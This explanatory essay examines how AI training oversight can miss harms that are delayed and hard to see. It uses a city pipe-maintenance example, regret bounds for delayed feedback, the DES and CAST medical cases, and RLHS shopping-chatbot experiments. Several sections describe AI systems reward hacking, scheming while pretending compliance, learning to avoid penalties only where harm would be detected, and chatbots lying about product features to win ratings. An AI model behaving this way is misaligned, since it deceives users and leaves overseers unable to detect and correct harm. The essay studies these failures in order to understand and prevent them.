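# Delayed and hard-to-see harms from AI systems, and why training oversight may miss them

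## What makes a harm delayed and hard to see

A delayed harm is damage that people can observe only long after the action that caused it. An illegible harm is damage that an evaluator cannot recognise by inspecting the action or its early results. Some actions of AI systems could cause harm that is both delayed and illegible. AI safety researchers have a particular reason to worry about this combination, because developers shape these systems largely by scoring what they do. Harm that nobody can see at the time of scoring does not affect the score, so training does nothing to discourage it. If the harmful option also looks more efficient or more helpful than the sound one, training will encourage it.

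### How scores shape an AI system

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which learn to produce text from a very large body of writing and can now also operate software, write code and draw up plans. After a model has learned from text, developers refine it for the work they want it to do, in a stage they call post-training. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, cites the report's scientists as saying that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage.

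Much of post-training repeats a loop of three steps. First, the model acts, for example by answering a question or proposing a plan. Next, an evaluator, who is a person working alone or with AI help, judges the act and gives it a score, which becomes the training reward. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make acts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The quality of an act affects the model only through the score.

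The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of those raters, score highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) breaks it into three steps. People first grade or compare samples of the model's output. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those grades. Finally, they adjust the first model to maximise the expected value of r̂(x), the reward model's score for an output x, plus a correction term that can keep the model from changing too much. The reward function that would match what the human actually wants, written r_H in the paper, does not appear in the quantity that training maximises. A model can therefore score well by producing good outputs or by exploiting the graders' mistakes.

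A reward of this kind is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers reward in place of what people care about. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that works on AI tools for reasoning, points out that nobody knows how to specify an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them". Developers therefore use proxies that do not fully separate things that seem good from things that are good.

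Developers can reward an AI system for its results or for its plans. Outcome-based training rewards the measured results of the system's actions. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose 2017 work helped popularise RLHF, describes how the system proposes actions, people carry them out, measure the results and decide how much they like them, and training then shifts the system towards actions with a higher expected reward. Process-based training instead rewards steps or plans that an evaluator approves, whatever results follow. Ought gives the example of an AI adviser for a business. Developers could train it on the company's returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor with the tools to examine them thoroughly. Ought expects most real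 systems to fall somewhere between.

### Two checks, and the harm that escapes both

People overseeing an AI system can judge a bad action beforehand and refuse it, or they can let it run, see the damage and train the system not to repeat it. They can't judge the action beforehand if it is too hard to understand, and they can't train against it if the damage appears too late.

| | **Prompt:** people can observe the damage soon | **Delayed:** people can observe the damage only long afterwards |
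|---|---|---|
| **Legible** | A cook leaves a pan of oil on a high flame and goes out. Anyone who sees it objects, and the fire starts within minutes. | A builder leaves the damp-proof layer out of a wall. The wall stays dry for a few winters, but an inspector who sees the gap knows what will follow. |
| **Illegible** | A host serves walnut cake to a guest with an allergy that nobody knows about. The cake looks fine, and the rash comes within the hour. | A householder lags a boiler with asbestos at a time when nobody in the trade knows the danger. The boiler runs well, and the lung disease comes decades later. |

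Only the asbestos gets past both checks. The inspector can stop the builder years before any damage appears because the inspector knows how damp gets into a wall. No inspection would have stopped the cake, but after seeing the guest's rash, the host will not serve it to that guest again. Similarly, an AI developer who sees a harm soon after it happens can lower the reward for the behaviour that caused it and retrain. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), calls this repair patching and notes that it works only if whoever supplies the reward can detect the bad behaviour. Patching also happens only after the first instance of harm, so it helps little when one instance is bad enough.

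A harm is delayed if a long time passes before anyone can observe the damage, even if the damage began immediately. Corrosion that starts on the first day but that no instrument detects for eight years is a delayed harm. How easy a harm is to see depends on who is looking. Asbestos lagging became a legible harm once builders learned what the fibres do, though the lagging itself had not changed, and a specialist with a week to spare will recognise damage that a hurried rater misses. A harm can leave the delayed, hard-to-see category when instruments or evaluators improve, and enter it when the work gets harder to follow.

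Delay also weakens an argument for scoring AI systems by their results. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) contrasts evaluators who approve outputs with evaluators who check outcomes. A system can game the approver by producing whatever the approver rewards, but pleasing an evaluator doesn't change an outcome, so only a narrower gap remains, between the outcome and its measurement. This is a fair point about results that have arrived by the time someone measures them, but the measurement misses any damage that arrives years later.

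### A city's water pipes

In an invented example, a city has an AI system plan maintenance for its water pipes. The main expense is relining, in which crews put a new lining inside an old pipe so that it lasts decades longer. The AI's plan saves money by postponing much of this work, which raises the rate of bursts, but only from year eight.

For seven years, the plan's measured results equal or beat those of a sound plan. Pipes burst no more often, and bills are lower. An evaluator gives the plan a good score whether they judge it on paper, after one year of results, or after five. Waiting longer within those seven years makes the error worse, because each winter without extra bursts adds to the evidence that the sound plan was wasting money.

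A competent evaluator would miss the harm because the plan spreads it across thousands of sections of pipe, each with a condition score and a date. Each postponement has a sensible reason, such as a recent inspection, a quiet street, or roadworks that will open the ground anyway in a few years. Postponing one section does little harm. The damage comes from all the postponements together, and from an assumption about how fast old joints weaken that the evaluator has no data to dispute. If the plan stated that the city would stop relining for eight years, the harm would still be delayed but easy to see, and any water engineer would reject the plan.

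Research on chatbots that people talk to for weeks or months also finds that individually harmless replies can add up to harm. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a paper on emotional harms from language models, distinguishes harms that arise in a single reply from those that need many turns or a long period of use. In the second case, an assessor may find no single reply to flag, and the timescale also affects whether the person harmed can notice the harm at all. According to *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), tests in which people pick the better of two replies in one sitting show how good a reply seems at the time but reveal much less about consequences such as regret or over-reliance.

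*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) calls the resulting blind spot trajectory neglect. People underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they assess isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They may then wrongly conclude that a system is safe for sustained use because no sampled output was unacceptable. For example, an evaluator might check fifty sections of pipe in the plan, find each postponement reasonable, and approve the whole plan. To avoid the opposite error, the paper adds, anyone who alleges this kind of harm has to specify the bad outcome and examine how it relates to the use of AI, since an absence of visible damage is also what we would expect if there were no harm.

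### Three ways such a plan could come about

The AI might be wrong. Perhaps it based its forecast on records from a city with drier soil, and nothing in its data showed the difference. Human planners make honest errors like this too. There is no particular reason for such errors to lean one way, so some plans would reline too late, and others would reline too early and waste money. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) makes the related point that even an aligned AI, which is trying to do what people want, will sometimes make mistakes, so one harmful act is not enough to conclude that a system is misaligned.

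A flawed reward can turn those scattered errors into a consistent bias. If the same mixture of plans is scored on its first seven years, the plans that reline too late come out ahead, because they spend less and have no more bursts than the others in that period. Training then repeatedly makes plans like them more likely. This can happen without any part of the system representing the bursts of year eight, let alone aiming at them. Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as an agent getting a high reward in a way that its designer would not want if the designer understood it, and postponing the relining fits that definition.

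Casper and colleagues describe a small example in which researchers trained a robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat images of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference on screen. A second camera would have exposed this at once. Exposing the problem with the pipe plan would take either an eight-year wait or a better understanding of joints.

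The most sinister origin for such a plan is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming planner would know about the bursts and would choose the plan because it served the planner's own purpose. Cold Takes' *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* uses an analogy to distinguish scheming from the effect of a flawed reward. An eight-year-old has to hire an adult to run a company, and chooses by watching how candidates perform in a trial. One candidate, the Sycophant, does whatever makes the child happy, regardless of the long term. Another, the Schemer, does whatever will win the job and plans to change course once hired. Watching the trial doesn't let the child tell them apart. In his 2023 talk, Christiano likewise treats reward hacking and deceptive alignment, which is close to scheming, as two separate routes to failure.

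*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* includes a small formal model of how an undetectable option affects a test. An AI under evaluation can comply, defect or pretend, where pretending means serving its own objective as far as it can with no risk of detection. A misaligned AI prefers defecting to pretending, and pretending to complying (u_comply < u_pretend < u_defect). The evaluator observes the same thing whether the AI complies or pretends, so the decision to deploy can depend only on whether it defected. A misaligned AI in this model never complies, because pretending gives it higher utility and leads to the same deployment decision. An action whose harm is delayed and hard to see is an obvious candidate for the pretending option.

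A flawed reward can lead training to cause delayed harm without any of this strategy. Let an action's true value be M − D, where M is what the evaluator can measure when scoring and D is the damage still to come. Training pushes M up. If D is unrelated to M across the available actions, the average D stays roughly the same, and the city has ordinary errors to deal with. If actions with a larger D also tend to have a larger M, training on M pushes D up too, and people end up worse off wherever D grows faster than M. The link is very close in the case of the pipes, because skipping the relining both saved the city money and caused the bursts. How often other work has this structure is an important empirical question.

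In *What failure looks like*, a March 2019 post, Christiano argued that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as fewer reported crimes, and harder ones, such as less crime. In 2021 he wrote a story about an automated economy that people can judge only by its results. Replying to readers of the earlier post, Christiano (2019) wrote that the videos people rate could "still look fine" after things had gone badly wrong. He also wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the 2023 talk he called these failures plausible and said that, if they were real, clear experimental evidence would probably come first. The scenarios depend on the claim that a score evaluators assign before the damage shows will favour some actions they would reject if they could see what follows.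 Researchers can test this claim without waiting for real harm by simulating the later consequences and comparing them with the score.

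## Why late evidence corrects training badly

Developers can still patch an AI system after it does harm that nobody foresaw. Christiano has worked out conditions under which such patching is good enough, and long delays violate one of them.

### When retraining is enough

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and care instead about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. The system can then handle an unfamiliar kind of decision badly for a while and improve once developers have trained it on the new cases. The definition excludes situations where a system can seize resources or corrupt its own training before anyone retrains it. Christiano proposed the low-stakes case as an easier problem to solve first.

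In his formal version, an AI system makes T decisions, one at each step t. U_t(y) is the expected value of having the system output y at step t and then behave as an aligned system would at every later step. The largest difference that a single output can make to U_t is ρ. The latency, k, is the number of steps between collecting data and using a model trained on it. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within O(ρk√T), which means at most a constant times ρk√T. The bound on the average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as decisions accumulate. The product ρk is roughly the damage that the system can do before retraining catches up. If that damage is large compared with everything at stake, the bound guarantees nothing useful.

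To see why a good objective would be enough, write y_t for the system's output and y*_t for the output of an aligned system. The total loss is then

Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

The losses add up in this way because U_t assumes good behaviour from the next step onwards, so each term covers the damage from only one decision. If developers could compute U_t and use it as the reward, each term would also be the amount by which the model falls short on its training objective. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model after each batch of examples, provably keeps such a sum within order √T when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum). Neural networks do not have convex loss functions, so Christiano relies on an informal argument that a similar bound should hold for them.

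When evidence arrives late, we can't compute U_t in time to retrain. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute it exactly, because the best decision may depend on facts that we get no feedback about for years. He settles for a system that does as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what people believe at the time.

When a harm takes L steps to appear, developers could wait for the real result before training on it. This raises the latency from k to k + L, and ρ(k + L) can be enormous even when each decision is minor. They could instead train immediately on an evaluator's estimate of U_t, but the bound then applies to the estimate, and retraining doesn't correct errors in it. If the estimate overrates the system's decisions relative to the sound ones by an average of ε, the true loss can grow as εT, in proportion to the number of decisions.

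Christiano himself points out that low stakes do not make a situation safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great damage, one step at a time, if people could not understand the steps. The city's pipe plan is similar, since no single postponement matters much.

### What delay costs a learner

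Learning theorists measure the cost of late feedback as regret, the amount by which a learner does worse than the best fixed strategy that it could have followed throughout. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, define it over n rounds. Leaving out any side information that the learner sees before choosing, their definition is

R_n = max_a Σ r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t),

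where a_t is the learner's choice in round t and r_t(a) is the reward that choice a would have earned. If R_n/n falls to zero, the learner ends up doing as well on average as the best fixed strategy.

The price of delay depends on how the world behaves. In a stochastic problem, the rewards of each option vary at random around an average that never changes. The algorithm that Joulani and colleagues propose for this case keeps a queue of results for each option and feeds them to an ordinary learning algorithm designed for prompt feedback. When the ordinary algorithm asks for an option whose queue is empty, the learner keeps choosing that option until a result arrives. Its expected regret satisfies

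E[R_n] ≤ E[regret without delay] + Σ_i Δ_i E[G*_i],

where Δ_i is how much worse option i is than the best option, and G*_i is the largest number of results from option i that are outstanding at any time. If no result takes longer than τ rounds, delay adds at most an amount of order τ. The learner pays this once, however long it goes on learning.

In an adversarial problem the rewards can change from round to round in any way, including the worst way for the learner. Here Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary algorithm. Each new decision goes to a copy that is not waiting for a result, and if all the copies are waiting, the learner creates another. Every copy gets its feedback before its next decision, but it sees only a fraction of the rounds. If f(n) bounds the regret without delay, and G is the expected maximum number of outstanding results, then

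E[R_n] ≤ (G + 1) · f(n/(G + 1)).

For many problems f(n) grows as √n, so the bound rises by a factor of √(G + 1). When G is 100, the bound on regret is about ten times as high as without delay, and the difference keeps growing with n. Joulani and colleagues showed that a penalty of this kind is unavoidable, but their proof covers only the case where the learner sees what every option would have earned.

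*An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) treats the more realistic case in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. With k options, n rounds and a total delay D summed over all rounds, the algorithm has regret of order √(kn) + √(D log k). When every result takes d rounds, D equals dn, and the regret matches an earlier lower bound up to constant factors. Ignoring those factors, the delay term averaged per decision falls to a tenth of the maximum loss once n reaches roughly 100·d·log k. With two options, that takes just under six years if the delay is one month, and about 550 years if the delay is eight years.

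The stochastic guarantee is too optimistic for any work in which conditions change faster than results arrive. In city planning, for example, materials, weather and the planning software all change. These changes aren't chosen to defeat the planner, and few real problems are as hard as the adversarial case.

If only some results are very late, a learner can ignore those rounds. Zimmert and Seldin show that each ignored round adds at most one unit of loss, the maximum possible in a round, and *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) proves that no algorithm can improve on the resulting bound without further assumptions. This doesn't help the city, where every postponement takes eight years to judge.

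*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) separates regret into a part that a learner would have even with immediate feedback and a part that depends on how far its predictions drift before the feedback arrives. This is a reason for a learner with delayed feedback to change slowly, but AI developers replace their models every few months.

### Counting the bad decisions

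Suppose that the city's AI planner makes 1,000 decisions a month, that 2% of them are bad, and that the first evidence of a bad decision appears 96 months after it is made. By the time evidence of the first bad decision appears, the planner has made 1,000 × 0.02 × 96 = 1,920 bad decisions. With a delay of one month, it would have made 20. Suppose also that the developer replaces the model every six months.

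| Delay before first evidence | Decisions awaiting evidence | Bad decisions among them | Model that receives the lesson |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 month | 1,000 | 20 | Usually the one that made the decision |
| 12 months | 12,000 | 240 | 2 generations later |
| 96 months | 96,000 | 1,920 | 16 generations later |

The count of 1,920 is a minimum, because the first extra burst in month 96 looks like any other and the planner keeps making the same mistake until somebody sees a pattern. Even after that, the remaining bad decisions will cause bursts over the next eight years unless the city picks them out of 96,000 decisions and relines those sections in time.

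Evidence that arrives 16 model generations late still has some value. The record of which joints failed remains true, so developers can use it to train any later model. Engineers can also learn from it and may then recognise the same mistake in a plan, as builders came to recognise asbestos, without another eight-year wait. However, the record describes the behaviour of a model that the city retired long ago. The current model may postpone different sections for different reasons, and nobody will have eight years of results for those decisions.

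### Tracing damage back to its cause

All the bounds above assume that each result eventually arrives with a label showing which decision produced it. In practice, people have to work out the connection themselves. A well-documented example from medicine is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage.

*Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* (Herbst, 2015) cites an estimate that 2 to 4 million women in the United States took DES during pregnancy. UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018) puts the number at 4.8 million. Herbst, who led the study that exposed the drug's harm, reports that the first examinations of the newborns showed no abnormalities. Doctors kept prescribing DES after a randomised trial published in 1953 found that it did not prevent miscarriage. The trial gave them no reason to suspect harm to the child.

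In 1966, doctors in Boston began to see young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. According to *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, an account of the 1971 study, physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital had never before recorded a vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. Herbst and his colleagues gathered eight cases in patients aged 15 to 22. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES and wondered whether it mattered.

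The researchers then found four comparison women for each patient, all born in the same hospital within five days of her, and asked every mother about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, compared with at most one of the other 32 mothers. The US Food and Drug Administration warned against using the drug in pregnancy that year.

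Eight cases were enough because the disease was almost unknown in young women, so any cluster needed an explanation and there were few other causes to rule out. The risk was small, at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters. The 1971 study also looked at 675 women who had received DES at another Boston hospital. It found one such cancer among their children and cited this as a reason for caution. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, fewer than one case would be expected. A doctor who had followed those families for twenty years would probably have concluded that the drug was safe.

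An increase in a common disease is harder to notice, as breast cancer shows. Researchers who later compared 4,653 exposed daughters with 1,927 unexposed women put the risk of breast cancer between the ages of 40 and 55 at 3.9% for the exposed women and 2.2% for the others. That is an excess of 17 cases per 1,000, far more than for vaginal cancer, but no clinic would have noticed it, because a doctor treating a 45-year-old for breast cancer has no reason to ask what her mother took in 1955. By the usual formula, a study needs about 1,600 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and someone has to suspect DES before recruiting them. Researchers already suspected DES only because of the rare cancers. Those cancers prompted the follow-up of exposed people in many countries, according to the review *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast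 Cancer*.

Burst pipes, like breast cancer, occur in every city, so engineers can't blame the plan just because some pipes burst. They would have to compare the sections it postponed with similar sections that crews relined on time. If one AI system has planned the whole network for eight years, few similar sections may be left to compare.

Theoretical bounds are worse when results aren't labelled with the decisions that caused them. Zimmert and Seldin mention a version of their problem in which unlabelled results from several rounds arrive mixed together. The best bound they cite for it is of order √(k·d·n·log k), where d is now the longest possible delay. The delay multiplies the number of options in this bound, whereas the two appear in separate terms when results are labelled. Even this version assumes that the learner's own decisions caused the whole loss, which a city looking at its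 bursts cannot assume.

### Early substitutes for late results

Besides simulating later consequences, people can look for a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the late outcome. The standard test for a surrogate comes from Prentice (1989). *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes it as A ⊥ Y | S, X, where A is the treatment, Y the long-term outcome, S the surrogate measurements, and X whatever people knew beforehand. This means that once someone knows S and X, learning A must not help them predict Y. For joint strength to qualify as a surrogate for bursting, two similar sections of pipe whose joints test equally strong after a year must have the same chance of bursting in year eight, whether or not a crew relined them.

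*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits this condition into two requirements. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, and no unobserved factor may influence both the early measurements and the late outcome. A single measurement rarely captures the whole effect, so Athey and co-authors proposed combining many into a surrogate index. Analysts first use historical records of early and late results to estimate μ(S, X), the average late outcome for people or pipes with given early measurements. They then run a short experiment, measure S, and calculate μ for each participant. The difference in average μ between the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect. This estimate is reliable only if Prentice's condition holds, the two groups differ only in treatment, and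 the historical link between early and late results still applies.

Predicting long-term results from early ones can work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index, which makes this kind of prediction, with the revenue a company actually received over 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment effect. A policy that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing policy. The index did better because it used the link between early and late results, which the company could learn from its historical data.

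Practitioners often use cruder methods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on how technology companies judge lasting effects, defines a short-run effect as one measured over 7 days or the length of a typical experiment. It also found practitioners using the term "surrogate index" for much simpler calculations, such as multiplying the short-run effect on a metric by a conversion factor. If the city did this with its one-year burst rate, it would approve the bad plan. A proper index based on joint strength could cut the delay to twelve months and the number of bad decisions to 240, provided the city has records linking joint strength to later bursts.

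The heart drugs encainide and flecainide show how badly a plausible surrogate can mislead. People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many premature beats. The two drugs suppress those beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they also prevent deaths. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and then randomised only those whose premature beats had decreased, so every patient in the comparison had passed the early test.

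The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count, after an average of 10 months, of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) attributes 43 of the deaths on the drugs to disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to control, compared with 16 on placebo. Nonlethal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so they would not have served as a warning. The investigators did not know how the drugs caused the deaths.

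CAST revealed the error within months because it had a placebo group and measured deaths. The trial also shows that a surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* describes an online example, in which a change to a service increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

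A surrogate is more likely to mislead in AI training than in a drug trial. The city would estimate its index from past plans by human engineers and use it to reward an AI system that can search through far more plans than any engineer. If some unusual plans keep the joints strong for a year but weaken the pipes in a way the index does not measure, training will tend to favor them. The index would overrate these plans because the link between early and late results in the engineers' plans does not hold for them.

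### What a late penalty teaches

Suppose the city eventually traces some of the bursts to the plan, and the developer penalises the decisions responsible. Christiano discusses what a system might learn from such a penalty. In his example, an AI misbehaves and breaks a server, and a person notices and gives the behaviour a low reward. Training could then produce a system that stops misbehaving, or one that misbehaves only after making sure that nobody will find out and lower its reward. Both would avoid the penalty, and in his view it is "very unclear" which one training selects.

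Penalties may teach a system to avoid harm rather than conceal it, partly because half-hearted concealment fails. Christiano thinks a system would probably make some small, detectable mistakes first, receive low rewards for them, and learn that people respond to bad behaviour by looking harder. To conceal a harm successfully, the system would have to predict accurately who will investigate and with what instruments, and for a delayed harm it would have to do so years ahead. A harmless action requires no such prediction, because no investigation would find harm in it. Developers can strengthen this effect by penalising many kinds of harm that people discovered in many different ways, so that the harm itself is the main thing the penalised cases have in common.

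We should expect the worse lesson because the penalty applies only to discovered harm. Suppose the city traces 480 of the 1,920 bad decisions, all 480 in streets with flow meters. The other 1,440 keep their good scores. A model trained on this record will learn to reline pipes in the metered streets and postpone work on the others, since that policy saves money and avoids penalties. The model can learn that policy without representing concealment.

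Suppose the system gets a reward g for the money saved by postponing a section, and a penalty P if someone later traces the damage, which happens with probability q. Its average reward is g − qP for postponing and 0 for relining on time, so it does better by postponing whenever q is below g/P. If P is ten times g, that means postponing every section with less than a 10% chance of discovery. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but doesn't deter postponement where q is zero. The city could raise q everywhere by auditing a random sample of all its postponed sections, but inspectors who don't understand the joints would still have to wait for the bursts.

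A model is therefore more likely to learn the better lesson when people discover most harms and do so in varied ways. It is most likely to learn the worse lesson from harms that are both delayed and hard to see, because training will never penalize many of them.

Christiano also worries that if developers train away each small, correctable incident, they risk overfitting to the problems people can correct, and a system might learn that misbehaviour succeeds only when it is too big to reverse. He regards the outcomes in his talk as speculative, with probabilities in the tens of percent. He says small local failures can be a great source of evidence, and hopes developers would not just add a very serious one to the training data as an example of what to avoid. Keeping such cases out of training would preserve them as a test for later models but leave the original fault uncorrected. Myopic training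 gives a system no reward for anything that happens after its current step. It would remove the incentive to hide later damage, but also any incentive from later results to prevent it.

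## What training on immediate judgement rewards

Because delayed results are hard to learn from, developers rely mostly on ratings that evaluators give before anyone has acted on the AI's answer or plan. If its value depends on what happens next, the rating is partly a forecast, which the evaluator bases largely on what the AI has told them. An AI system can therefore raise its rating either by giving advice that leads to a better outcome or by making the evaluator expect one, and training reinforces both.

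Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe this in *RLHS* as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A shopper's guess about how good a product is may be fairly accurate when nobody gains by changing it. When training rewards a model for raising that guess, the model drifts towards what they call "positive illusion", inventing or exaggerating good points and playing down bad ones.

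### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues consider a person who talks to an AI system until time k and then acts for N more steps. The person's utility over that period is

U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N.

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is what the person does, θ stands for the person's preferences, and r is how much someone with those preferences values that step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

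Let z be the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, including everything they now believe. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if the world is really in state s and the person acts on z. In slightly simplified notation, the two values are

foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w).

E means the average over possible states. b(s | z) is the probability the person assigns to state s after the conversation. P(s | w) is the probability a simulator assigns to s given its own information, w. The simulator, or world model, is an AI model that predicts outcomes.

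The state of mind z appears in both formulas because a misled person acts on the false belief in both. In the foresight value, the false belief also determines what the person expects the action to lead to. In the hindsight value, the simulator supplies the outcome, and developers can keep the conversation out of the simulator's input so that the AI's claims can't affect it.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three sets in the shop has it. Buying a set without 8K is worth −1, leaving with nothing is worth 0, and buying the cheapest set with 8K would be worth 1. If the chatbot admits that none of the sets has 8K, the shopper leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest set has 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure that this is true, the shopper buys the set. The foresight value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1)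 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1, because the simulator uses the set's real specification. Training on foresight therefore makes the lie more likely, while training on hindsight makes the honest answer more likely. With these numbers, the lie has a higher foresight value than the honest answer whenever the shopper is more than 50% sure that the claim is true.

### Experiments with shopping advice

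Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that gave advice on products, restaurants and online courses. Each shopping scenario offered three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features. The description confirmed each feature, ruled it out or left it unspecified. The chatbot saw all of this, while the shopper had to ask for it.

The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the main experiments, a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as both the shopper and the simulator. The shopper dealt with the chatbots of two rival shops and picked the service it preferred. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these preferences for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated another 1,200 examples for testing.

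Under immediate feedback, the shopper compared the shops straight after the conversations. Under partial hindsight, it first decided what to buy and learned whether the purchase met its requirement. Under oracle hindsight, it received full information about the outcome.

True utility was −1 for a purchase that lacked the required feature and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of a suitable version divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest cost $1,438 would score 0.77. Satisfaction was a rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to −1 to 1.

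The main training methods were proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which scores new replies with a reward model as training goes on, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot on a fixed set of preferences. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose steadily and true utility fell below zero. With hindsight, both rose. Llama-2-7B finished with these averages:

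| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The shoppers who scored −0.71 on average would have done better to buy nothing. The lowest score for a purchase is −1, so at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they needed, yet most gave the service the top rating. PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because it scores new replies during training and so has more chances to reinforce those that impress the shopper. Satisfaction was much lower after training with hindsight, as we should expect when the chatbot admits that some products are disappointing. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern on restaurants and courses.

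The shopper was a language model, so Liang and colleagues compared it with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its choices of action matched people's 95% of the time. The match on preferences is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of about 75% could also produce it.

In a study that followed, 200 people each used one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots, both trained with DPO. Each participant had a product requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. Participants then rated the chatbot. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

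The initial ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After the outcomes were known, the immediate-feedback chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's was 3.71. The immediate-feedback chatbot also had lower average true utility (−0.16 compared with 0.43) and a higher rate of regret (64% compared with 23%). Its initial ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility. A developer who looked only at the initial ratings would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight chatbot.

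Training on the shopping task also changed Llama-3-8B's results on unrelated tests. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up statements, its question-answering accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight. Its average scores on TrustLLM's hallucination tests were 44%, 43% and 50%, in the same order, and it refused 62%, 58% and 71% of requests for private information. Its sycophancy score, which measures how much its answers shifted with the user's stated preferences, was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, but nearly all of them show the model doing worse after immediate feedback and better after hindsight.

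Hindsight can still miss a better option if it covers only the one the user chose. Liang and colleagues describe a shopper who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only option A and claimed that nothing else qualified. The shopper bought it and was satisfied because the racks were adjustable. The purchase scores 0.81 on the utility scale, but the shopper could have had 1.

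### Simulating the pipe plan

In the shopping experiments, the outcome depended mostly on one fact about the product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real situations with many stages may need more elaborate simulations. A simulation of the city's pipes would have to cover more than eight years, because a shorter one would show the evaluator only the savings.

They also prove a bound on the error that comes from stopping early. If the value of a single step lies between r_min and r_max, then N steps of hindsight misjudge the difference between two systems by at most

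γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

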